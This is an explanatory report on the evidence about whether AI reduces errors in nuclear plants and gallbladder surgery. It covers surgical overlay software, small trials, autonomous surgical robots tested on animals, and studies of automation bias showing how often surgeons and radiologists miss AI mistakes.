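Even if AI reduced errors, the improvement would be slow to appear in the records. Suppose US reactors average 50 significant events a year and AI prevents 10% of them. The average would fall to 45, but the yearly count typically varies by about seven in either direction by chance. Researchers would need about 15 years of data from before the change and another 15 from after it to be reasonably confident that the number had fallen. Plants would replace equipment and change procedures many times in that period,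 so it would be difficult to tell whether AI had caused the drop.

Staffing could also change. Lauderdale of Atomic Canyon told Axios that AI should help workers do more and never replace them. Richard Vilim of Argonne National Laboratory, which developed a diagnostic tool called PRO-AID, sees an advantage in giving simpler work to a machine. Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* quotes him as saying that "when someone retires, you don't need to replace him or her". If a plant added AI and reduced its staff in the same year, its event count would reflect both changes.

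Minor errors are more common than significant events, so a study of them could give an answer sooner. Plants already collect reports of such errors, but AI now helps to write and sort those reports. The number of recorded errors could rise as a plant becomes safer if the software makes reporting easier, or fall as the plant becomes more dangerous if the software wrongly dismisses some reports as unimportant. To find out whether the plant had become safer, someone would have to check a sample of its work and reports without using the AI.

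## Does AI reduce errors in surgery?

Surgeons can film keyhole operations for software to analyse and experts to judge afterwards, which gives surgical researchers an advantage over nuclear researchers. Researchers have used these videos to show that AI can label anatomy and that its labels change surgeons' decisions. Nobody seems to have shown that AI reduces bile duct injuries. Robots acting by themselves have completed parts of operations on animals, but too few times to show how often they would fail.

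### How software reads a gallbladder operation

Many developers want their software to help surgeons complete the critical view of safety, in which only two structures are left entering the gallbladder. The view protects the patient because the main bile duct runs past the gallbladder, so those two structures should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery, which the surgeon needs to cut.

Surgeons often cut without completing the critical view of safety, and may not realise it. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which surgeons recorded the view in writing for 72% of operations, but reviewers who watched the videos found it in only 35%. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) also describes written reports as inaccurate.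 Software that assessed the view independently could therefore help even a surgeon who knows to complete it before cutting and believes they have done so.

To build such software, surgeons draw outlines on thousands of video frames, and a neural network learns to assign each pixel of a new frame to a category, which can be anatomical, such as duct, artery or liver. GoNoGoNet, one of the best-known systems, instead learns where experts would consider it safe to dissect (the "Go" zone) and where they would not (the "No-Go" zone). In a Toronto trial, the surgeon sees a green overlay on safe areas and a red one on unsafe areas, according to the trial's registry entry, University Health Network's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2022) describes DeepCVS, which first outlines the anatomy, then assesses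 whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view of safety.

The colours these systems use are not standard. Sonoda and colleagues at Keio University in Tokyo built a system that marks the area requiring caution in green and the surface of the gallbladder in blue. A surgeon who had trained with GoNoGoNet and then moved to a hospital with the Tokyo system could mistake the green caution area for a safe one.

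In *Validation of an artificial intelligence platform*, Laplante, Namazi and colleagues (2023) compared GoNoGoNet with a panel of six expert surgeons. Both marked the zones on 47 still frames from 25 operations.

| | Safe zone | Dangerous zone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the experts' zone that the software also marked | 52% | 80% |
| Share of the software's zone that the experts also marked | 70% | 84% |
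| Share of all pixels classified correctly | 92% | 92% |

The 92% is the least informative number here. Much of each frame belongs to neither zone, and the software gets credit for leaving those parts blank. Missing half of the safe zone is probably harmless, since it only makes the software look overcautious. It is more worrying that the software failed to mark a fifth of the area that experts considered dangerous, and that 30% of the area it marked as safe was not in the experts' safe zone. (Some of that 30% may be tissue on which the experts couldn't agree.)

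Cosma and colleagues describe a later study that applied GoNoGoNet to videos of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Surgeons used their instruments outside the software's safe zone more often in the injury cases, which suggests that the zones are related to real danger. But the movements that caused the injuries occurred in areas the software marked as safe as well as in dangerous and unmarked areas. In some of these operations, a surgeon who stayed within the safe zone might still have injured the duct.

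### From recorded video to the operating room

Cosma and colleagues searched five databases up to 15 August 2026 and found 39 reports that directly developed or evaluated AI of this kind. They classified each report by the most advanced stage it had reached.

| Most advanced stage | Reports |
|---|---|
| Proof of concept on recorded images | 5 |
| Test on separate operations from the same source | 19 |
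| Test on operations from a later period or from other hospitals | 8 |
| Live trial run in an operating room | 6 |
| Monitoring after hospitals had started using the software | 1 |
| Comparison showing a benefit to patients | 0 |

The first two rows contain 24 of the 39 reports. The reports represent fewer than 39 independent research efforts, because many come from a handful of programmes that kept extending their own systems and reusing their own videos.

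Early results can be very misleading. One model's outlines overlapped with the correct ones by 96%, but its developers had randomly divided individual frames between training and testing. Frames taken a moment apart look nearly identical, so many of the test images were near-copies of training images. When researchers tried the model on images from elsewhere, it missed large parts of the anatomy. Another system detects when the surgeon cuts the cystic duct and saves the preceding minutes of video as a record of the view. The saved clip was good enough to judge the view in 91% of operations at first, but in only 75% when researchers tested the system at four hospitals.

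A detector can also be nearly useless despite a high accuracy score. Cosma and colleagues describe software that looks for the main bile duct in operations where surgeons had used a fluorescent dye. It classified 94% of short clips correctly. But the duct was visible in 468 of the 499 clips, so a program that always reported a visible duct would also have scored 94%. The software correctly classified six of the 31 clips in which the duct was not visible.

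Two groups have tested AI that assesses the critical view during surgery, each in 40 planned operations. One system agreed with three independent surgeons in every case. The other confirmed the view in 33 of the 34 operations where the surgeon reported achieving it, and in none of the six where the surgeon did not. Those six matter most, because a false confirmation could encourage a surgeon to cut, but six is a very small sample. Software that wrongly confirmed the view in a third of such cases would still have about a 9% chance of getting all six right.

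The second study also used the operating surgeon's own report as the correct answer. This is a reasonable way to test whether the software works in a live operation, but not whether it can detect a surgeon's mistake. If the surgeon was wrong and the software was right, the software's answer would have been counted as an error.

Nearly all the evidence comes from easier operations. *The digital scalpel* points out that most were single-hospital studies of planned operations on largely uninflamed gallbladders, the cases in which a good surgeon least needs help. Inflammation and scarring cause much of the difficulty in identifying the ducts, and they also change how everything looks on camera. Cosma and colleagues agree that AI may be most valuable in difficult operations, and that the evidence is weakest there.

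### What happens when surgeons see the AI's output

Sonoda and colleagues tested their overlay on ten trainee surgeons in their fifth or sixth year after graduation, most of whom had done dozens of gallbladder removals. The trainees watched ten-second clips and answered a question about the last frame of each, either about a safe place to make the first incision or about the outline of the gallbladder's surface. Each trainee saw half of the operations with the AI overlay and half without, so each percentage below is based on 50 answers.

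| Question | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe incision point | 58% | 90% |
| Outline of the gallbladder | 70% | 92% |

The paper's discussion gives slightly different figures, 64% and 62% without AI and 90% and 88% with it. By either set, the gain was between 22 and 32 percentage points, which is large for people with this much experience.

However, the overlay drew the same landmarks that the questions were about, so a trainee could do well by following it. That would be fine in practice if the overlay were always right, but the study excluded patients with moderate or severe inflammation, and the software's developers trained it on frames where the anatomy was clearly visible. The trainees were also looking at a screen, where they did not have to control bleeding and could not harm a patient. The pilot is good evidence that trainees can understand and use an accurate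 overlay, but it provides little evidence about whether they would injure fewer patients.

Cosma and colleagues describe another experiment in which surgeons interpreted recorded images with and without an overlay of the anatomy. The overlay changed 27% of their answers. Reviewers judged 70% of the changed answers to be safer, so about 19% of all answers improved, while about 8% changed without becoming safer. Some of those changes may have been harmless, but surgeons do sometimes follow bad advice. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) reports an experiment in which surgeons accepted three in five incorrect AI suggestions.

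The only report from hospitals already using the software is about SurgSmart, which assesses the critical view during the operation. Its developers trained and tested it on 377 videos from 17 hospitals, then installed it in three. *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) reports that scores for the view rose significantly at all three hospitals and that 15 of the 18 surgeons who used it improved. This is the best evidence so far that AI can change what surgeons do with real patients.

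The improvement could have several causes, since there was no comparison group of surgeons working without the software over the same period. Surgeons who know that a program is grading every operation may dissect more carefully, even if its grades are inaccurate. They may also show the finished view to the camera more clearly, which would raise the score without making the dissection safer. More careful dissection would still be good for patients, at least until the surgeons got used to being graded.

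AI can also help after the operation. In a randomised study of 18 surgeons from 10 hospitals, which Cosma and colleagues include as supporting evidence, coaching with AI support improved the surgeons' technique and made them more likely to achieve the view. Coaching can't warn anyone during an operation, but an AI mistake is less dangerous here because the surgeon and coach have time to look at the video and disagree with the AI.

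### The trials in Toronto and Strasbourg

Two registered trials test AI during gallbladder removal in patients. In the Toronto trial (NCT07186803), investigators plan to randomise ten surgeons to operate with or without AI, each on five patients. Surgeons in the AI group can see GoNoGoNet and DeepCVS on a monitor, switch between them, or turn them off. According to University Health Network, expert surgeons will watch videos of the operations and judge whether each reached the critical view, without knowing which group the video came from. The investigators will also measure how much of the dissection stayed on the safe side of an anatomical line, and check patients' records 30 days after surgery.

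IHU Strasbourg's trial, *Smart Intraoperative Reminder to Implement Safety Principles in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (NCT06895200), is for 40 patients having planned rather than emergency operations, so it will probably include few badly inflamed gallbladders. Its software reminds the surgeon to check the view before dividing the cystic duct, which is simpler than drawing zones. The investigators hope that a well-timed reminder will help without disturbing the operation. A reminder could come too late or too often, but unlike an overlay it can't label the wrong duct as safe.

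Neither trial appears to have published results. The Strasbourg trial was due to finish in May 2026 and the Toronto trial in July, but registry listings such as Clinical Trials Finder still show the Toronto trial as recruiting. The Toronto hospital's charity nevertheless tells donors that the green and red zones are already in use in gallbladder and colorectal cancer surgery, "significantly reducing the chance of error" (UHN Foundation's *In skilled hands*). That claim is premature, because the hospital is running a randomised trial to test a similar claim.

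The Strasbourg group has been more careful. It had previously run several neural networks at once during live operations, and BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room* says surgeons and staff thought the predictions could be useful. The researchers concluded that they had shown the technology was feasible, but needed to understand how to fit it into surgeons' work before recommending it for patients. Cosma and colleagues report that the group tested the system in three operations and didn't show its predictions to the operating surgeon.

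Both trials are small. If surgeons in Toronto reach the view in 35% of operations without AI, AI would have to raise this to about 72% for a trial with 25 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The real chance is lower because operations by the same surgeon tend to resemble each other. The software could therefore help surgeons even if the trials detect no improvement.

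### Why the trials don't count injuries

Patients care about injuries, not views, but major bile duct injuries are too rare for an ordinary trial to count. Suppose 0.3% of patients have such an injury without AI and the software halves this to 0.15%. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the injury rates without and with AI. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a two-sided 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The expression in square brackets is about 0.00449, and the squared difference is 0.00000225. Dividing the first by the second gives 1,995, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 15,660 patients in each group.

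| What the trial counts | Without AI | With AI | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical view achieved | 35% | 70% | about 28 |
| Major injury, if AI prevents half | 0.3% | 0.15% | about 15,660 |
| Major injury, if AI prevents a fifth | 0.3% | 0.24% | about 117,400 |

A trial of the second kind would have to enrol more than 31,000 patients to observe about 70 injuries. Sonoda and colleagues report 118,825 keyhole gallbladder removals in Japan in 2023, so the trial would need more than a quarter of the country's annual total. The third row may be more realistic, because surgeons won't heed every correct warning, and that trial would need almost two years of Japan's operations.

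Measuring the view is therefore sensible, but better views might not reduce injuries. If surgeons fail to complete the view in 65% of operations and injure 0.3% of all patients, then at most about 1 in 220 operations without the view leads to an injury. AI could help surgeons complete the view in many easy cases where they would have cut the right duct anyway, and prevent hardly any injuries.

Cosma and colleagues note that completing the view is sometimes unsafe or impossible when the gallbladder is badly inflamed, and the surgeon may do better to remove only part of it or switch to open surgery. A trial that counts only completed views would record that decision as a failure, and software that prompted the surgeon to continue could do harm while scoring better on that measure.

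Reviewers also need to agree on what a complete view is. The 35% figure above came from a video study, but in an earlier study of SurgSmart, the complete view was present in only 4% of 431 operations. Surgeons in the SurgSmart study may have been less careful, but a gap this large suggests that the standards differed too.

Cosma and colleagues suggest a way to study injuries without one very large conventional trial. Hospitals could start using the software at different, randomly chosen times, and researchers could use existing patient registries to compare injuries before and after each start. This would still take years and tens of thousands of patients, but most of the data would be collected during ordinary care. The case for AI depends on the fraction of bile duct injuries it prevents, which will remain unknown until someone does such a study.

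### Where the evidence on outcomes is stronger

AI-assisted surgery lacks randomised trials, but AI-assisted colonoscopy, an examination rather than an operation, has them. The software marks possible polyps on live video of the bowel. In most trials, doctors who used it found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in more of their patients. This gain comes from the AI, because doctors steer the same kind of camera by hand with or without the software, and the marks on the screen are the main difference.

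These trials were possible because adenomas are common. If doctors found them in 35% of patients without AI and 45% with it (round numbers for illustration), a trial would need only about 370 patients in each group, according to the formula above. But finding an adenoma doesn't necessarily prevent a cancer, and many of the extra adenomas found with AI are small. Doctors who use the software during colonoscopies may also become worse at spotting polyps without it.

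The comparison with colonoscopy is encouraging for gallbladder AI, since in both cases software points out something visible on a screen but easy to overlook. However, a false "safe" mark on the main bile duct could contribute to a serious injury, whereas a false mark during colonoscopy usually takes up a few seconds of the doctor's time or leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

Improvements in surgery can also come from mechanical guidance that involves no AI. Some spinal robots hold a guide along a path that the surgeon has planned on a scan, so that a screw goes into the bone at the right angle. Any improvement in screw placement comes mainly from the scan and the steady arm. Such results are not evidence for AI, even though mechanical guidance and AI are sold in similar-looking machines.

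Robotic gallbladder removal gives the surgeon a better view and a more comfortable position, but these don't necessarily help the surgeon recognise the main bile duct. SAGES (2025), a US society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, describes the evidence comparing its outcomes with those of ordinary keyhole surgery as mixed. It also found that surgeons using robots don't consistently follow the principles of safe gallbladder removal, including the critical view.

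AI guidance is spreading to other operations before this kind of evidence exists. Surgeons in London used AI guidance in a brain tumour operation in May 2026, which TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026) describes as a first. One operation can show that the system works in an operating room, but not that it makes surgery safer.

### Robots that operate by themselves

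The systems described so far advise a surgeon who does the cutting. Researchers have also built robots that carry out surgical steps themselves, which could in principle prevent slips of the hand as well as errors of recognition. An earlier robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), stitched together sections of intestine in live animals. According to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026), STAR relied on planning software designed for the task and on markers that helped it follow the tissue.

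SRT-H, the gallbladder robot that Axel Krieger and his colleagues built, learned instead by imitating what people did in recorded demonstrations (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *SRT-H*, Johns Hopkins University, July 2025). The training material included 17 hours of video of researchers removing gallbladders from dead animals (heise online, *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*). Captions described the task in each video, according to Electronics360, so the system could connect words with movements.

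SRT-H has two parts. A planner generates a short instruction in ordinary language based on the scene, and a second model turns the instruction into movements of the robot's arms. If the second model makes an error, such as closing a gripper beside the duct instead of around it, the planner can issue a correction without a person stepping in, for example to move the arm slightly to the left and try again.

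Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, and it succeeded on all eight. It carried out a sequence of 17 tasks, including identifying the duct and artery, clipping them and cutting between the clips. Nordqvist (2026) adds in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that it also coped when the researchers changed its starting position or the appearance of the tissue. It was slower than a human surgeon.

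Kim and colleagues claim only "step-level autonomy" for the robot, which did the clipping and cutting, though some reports describe this one part of the operation as removing a gallbladder. Surgeons who injure the main bile duct have often already misidentified it while clearing away the tissue around it, before they place any clips. The experiment therefore didn't test the part of the operation where an autonomous robot's safety most needs to be shown. It also used tissue outside the body, which doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing. If the robot misses its grip on such tissue, it can try again, but in a patient the first attempt might tear an artery.

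Eight successes out of eight also leave a lot of uncertainty about how often the robot would fail, even on the same kind of tissue. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁸. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

*(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31*

A robot that failed nearly a third of the time could therefore have produced this result by luck. The true failure rate is probably lower, but the experiment can't rule out one that high. Showing with the same confidence that the robot fails in fewer than 0.3% of cases, the rough rate of major bile duct injury used above, would take about 1,000 successes in a row.

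Researchers have since moved from dead tissue to live animals. Yee and colleagues attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix from four live rabbits. They trained a model on these and let it control two robot arms in four other rabbits. It removed the appendix in three of them, taking 15 to 34 seconds each time to grasp the appendix, lift it and cut it with an electrically heated instrument. In the fourth rabbit, a safety mechanism stopped one arm before the AI had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week.

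The surgeon positioned the instruments, could take back control at any moment, and pressed a key to indicate which phase the operation was in. The researchers had trained a separate model to recognise the phase from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's only 25% of the time during these operations. The robot could therefore make the right movements but had no reliable way to determine when to make them. Based only on the three rabbits in which the AI took control, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 63%.

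Yee and colleagues also found that accuracy on recorded data can be a poor guide to safety. They compared 31 designs in a simulator before choosing one. In one series, the models got better at predicting the surgeon's recorded movements, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. This result comes from 16 simulator runs per design, but it is a reason to be wary of the many gallbladder studies that report only how well software matches recorded images.

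*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from two live pigs. One held the operating instruments and the other handled the camera. The robots were not autonomous, as a senior surgeon controlled the operation from a console throughout. The study shows that a humanoid can hold surgical tools, but it provides little evidence about whether AI prevents errors.

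Nordqvist wrote in September 2026 that autonomous surgery of the SRT-H kind remained preclinical. However, the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *AI-Assisted Cholecystectomy Study* has begun to bring some of these tasks to patients. It started in June 2026 and covers ten patients having robotic gallbladder removal. The surgeon operates most of the robot's arms as usual, while software controls one arm that holds tissue out of the way and places clips, within limits set beforehand. The surgeon can direct this arm by voice. The study is meant to test whether this is feasible and safe and how well it fits into the operation, and is expected to finish in November 2029. No results seem to be available yet. Even if all ten operations succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate will be 26%.

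## Do operators and surgeons catch the machine's mistakes?

Most AI tools for control rooms and operating rooms leave the decision to a person, so their safety depends partly on how often that person notices a wrong output. In experiments, surgeons and radiologists have missed many of the errors researchers showed them, sometimes more than half. No comparable count seems to exist for licensed reactor crews. The nuclear evidence mostly concerns how a control room should show operators what its automation is doing.

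### Acting on wrong advice, and failing to act without it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence. It can lead to *errors of commission*, such as a surgeon cutting where an overlay has wrongly marked the tissue as safe, and *errors of omission*, such as an operator overlooking a falling water level because the diagnostic software has raised no alert. Errors of omission are probably harder to prevent, because wrong advice at least gives the person something specific to check.

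*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (2026) warns that the machine's mistakes are harder to catch in surgery, because surgeons work under time pressure and a probability given to two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify.

People also make the opposite error and reject good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

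Automation bias may have less to do with machines than its name suggests, because people who are unsure tend to rely on advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases.

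### Nineteen surgeons and a mock AI

The most direct test on surgeons appeared in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026. According to STITCHES, a surgical newsletter, Morais, Godbole and colleagues gave 19 surgeons a set of 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. Mock-up overlays on the frames suggested where to cut, and some of the suggestions were wrong. The surgeons could accept or reject each suggestion.

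| | Surgeons accepted it | Surgeons rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct suggestion** | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| **Wrong suggestion** | 60.6% (43 of 71) | 39.4% (28 of 71) |

Overall, the surgeons made the right choice 65.4% of the time. The reported percentages are consistent with about 160 correct suggestions and 71 wrong ones. If that is right, a surgeon who accepted every suggestion would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons were. They avoided 28 errors by rejecting wrong suggestions but made about 37 by rejecting correct ones.

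The two kinds of error are not equally serious. A surgeon who accepts a wrong suggestion may cut the wrong structure, whereas one who rejects a correct suggestion will often just look again. But the surgeons clearly had trouble telling the suggestions apart. Suppose they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 suggestions, they would catch four of the ten wrong ones and reject 229 of the correct ones. (They would presumably come to trust such a system more, which would reduce the second number and probably the first.)

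The experiment has several limits. Surgeons in a real operation can move the camera, pull the tissue aside or ask a colleague, but here they had only a still frame. The researchers chose the errors, which may have been more or less convincing than those of real software. About three in ten suggestions seem to have been wrong, an error rate no hospital would tolerate. With only 71 decisions, fewer than four per surgeon, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, or in a wider range if a few surgeons accounted for many of the acceptances.

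The acceptance rate alone also doesn't measure automation bias, because some surgeons might have chosen the same wrong spot without the overlay, just as surgeons have mistakenly cut the main bile duct without AI. The result shows that a hospital should not assume a surgeon will catch a wrong overlay, but not that surgeons would miss 60% of errors during an operation.

A second experiment with surgeons used written reasoning instead of images. Leon and colleagues asked surgeons to rate five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases (described in Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*). The surgeons then saw experts' reference answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.6% of the ratings from approval to disapproval and 2.6% from disapproval to approval. Their main error had been to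 accept plausible but wrong reasoning, and they noticed some of it only when they had an independent answer to compare it with.

### What happens to experienced radiologists

Radiologists have worked with AI for longer than operators and surgeons have, and researchers have studied their mistakes in more detail. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram to a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The system's first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

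| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, experienced radiologists did much better than less experienced ones, though even the very experienced got more than half of these cases wrong. Experience made almost no difference when the advice was correct, so a hospital that only measures staff performance with a working AI would struggle to identify who could catch its mistakes.

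As Sánchez points out, the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than for systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients. The table also compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. Correct advice probably helped the radiologists, so the harm from wrong advice is likely smaller than the gap between the columns.

In a smaller study, an AI's false alarms swayed inexperienced readers but had no overall effect on very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without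 it.

But experience may help much less when the AI fails to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. Among cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

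Eye tracking showed that the readers looked at the missed cancers less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This is a small change for such a large drop in detection, so some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

False marks did much less damage in the same study. Where the AI had marked healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% without AI. The test set contained 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms among only 60 cases, so these percentages don't describe routine screening. They do suggest that developers should be careful about reducing false alarms if doing so makes the AI miss more cancers.

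Automation bias has also affected patients outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computerised heart tracings in which the software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. How well people catch errors evidently varies a lot with the task and with how convincing the error is, so a plant or hospital can't apply a percentage from one of these studies to its own staff.

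### When AI helps despite the bias

AI can improve accuracy overall despite automation bias. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 cases of possible knee ligament injury. AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, which lowered accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, much less than the 9.2 points gained with AI.

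Large trials have had similar results. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people. Slightly fewer cancers came to light between screenings with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 instead of 1.76), though there should have been more if radiologists had been overlooking many cancers that the AI missed.

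Focusing on the areas that AI flags seems to produce both the benefit and the harm. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, and that they detected cancer more accurately. This helps if the AI flags the right area, but a cancer elsewhere in the image gets less scrutiny.

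The average result is a sensible way to judge a screening programme. It is less useful for a reactor, where a single missed error could matter more than thousands of slightly better decisions. The important number there is how often the AI and the person fail together.

### Why a second check is weaker than it looks

Suppose an AI gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, and the person checking it misses 1% of its errors. If the two failures are independent, 1 in 10,000 answers (0.01 × 0.01) will be wrong and get past the checker. The experiments above suggest that the two failures often aren't independent, so this calculation may make a human check look more valuable than it is.

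Nuclear engineers already adjust for a similar problem between people. In THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a method of human reliability analysis that the NRC published in 1983, an analyst estimates *N*, the probability that a person would fail at the second of two tasks if the two were unrelated. The analyst then judges how closely the tasks are linked and uses the matching formula to find the probability of failing at the second task after a failure at the first. The table applies these formulas to an AI that is wrong 1% of the time and a person with *N* = 0.01.

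| Dependence | Formula | Share of the AI's errors that the person misses | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) ÷ 20 | 6% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) ÷ 7 | 15% | about 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *N*) ÷ 2 | 50.5% | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

With high dependence, the person only halves the AI's error rate instead of cutting it by a factor of 100. The formulas were made for human tasks, such as two operators checking the same valve, and are only an illustration here. Nobody has shown which row fits a crew with an AI adviser. The NRC lists dependence among the key gaps in its data even for human tasks.

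The formulas also show why a better-qualified checker may not solve the problem. However small *N* gets, the person still misses at least 5% of errors under low dependence, 14% under moderate dependence and 50% under high dependence. Suppose training makes an operator ten times more reliable when working alone, so that *N* falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The rate of undetected errors then falls to 1 in 100,000 if there is no dependence, but barely changes if dependence is high. Reducing dependence from high to low instead would cut undetected errors by a factor of more than eight.

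The person's and the machine's mistakes can be dependent even if the person never defers to the machine, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 10% of gallbladders are badly inflamed, and the AI and the surgeon each fail in 10% of these cases and in none of the others. Each then fails in 1% of all operations. Both fail in 10% × 10% × 10% of operations, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the rate for independent failures. In a control room, a broken sensor could have the same effect by misleading both the software and the operator.

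### Seeing into the machine, and seeing through it

Showing operators more of what the machine is doing can help them catch errors. Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen write in *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* that an operator needs to keep track of the automation's state, what that state means for the plant, and what the automation will do next. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) likewise hold in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that operators must be able to understand and predict the automation's behaviour.

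Engineers call this transparency, but they use the word in two almost opposite senses. *Seeing into* the machine means that its inner workings are visible, such as its current goal and the readings behind its advice. *Seeing through* the machine means that it is unobtrusive enough for the person to concentrate on the process itself. For example, a surgeon using a da Vinci robot watches the tissue without thinking about how the robot filters out tremor.

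A machine that people don't notice is pleasant to use while it works but can be dangerous when it fails. Boeing left the 737 Max's flight-control software out of the pilots' manual, so before the two crashes the pilots could feel its effects but had little information about what was causing them. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, which draws lessons for nuclear power, calls the crashes "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency".

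Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested the first sense in nuclear simulator experiments. Operators performed better when the displays showed what component-level automation, such as the controller for a single valve, was doing. If a tank starts to leak, the controller may open the valve further and keep the level steady, so an operator who sees only the level will think nothing is wrong. A display that also shows the valve opening helps the operator detect the leak.

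In the third experiment, the automation took control and carried out steps of a procedure, and the benefit did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent. The benefit may have been absent because a valve controller has a simple state that fits on a display, whereas operators following a program through a procedure have to keep up with a changing plan. An AI that diagnoses faults and recommends responses is more like that program than a valve controller, so the positive result may not apply to the tools now in development.

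*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 experiments in various fields and found that transparency tended to help overall, though results varied a good deal. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but letting them choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting. A control room designer who is unsure how much detail to show therefore can't count on solving the problem by leaving the choice to operators.

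### Remedies for over-reliance

An explanation written by the AI differs from a display of valve positions because it may not reflect how the AI reached its answer. Sánchez notes that many explanation methods construct an approximation after the AI has made its prediction, and that different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. A persuasive explanation could make a surgeon trust a wrong answer more. This makes it hard for operators to check an AI by its stated reasons, unless they can compare those reasons with instruments that the AI didn't use.

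One remedy is for people to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Someone who has already committed to an answer will at least notice a disagreement. This should also help with errors of omission, since the person has to search the whole image before the AI can direct their attention. The closest evidence is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. Their overall performance improved with AI, but there was a 7% rate of automation bias, which Aubreville defined as wrong advice overturning a judgement that the expert had previously got right.

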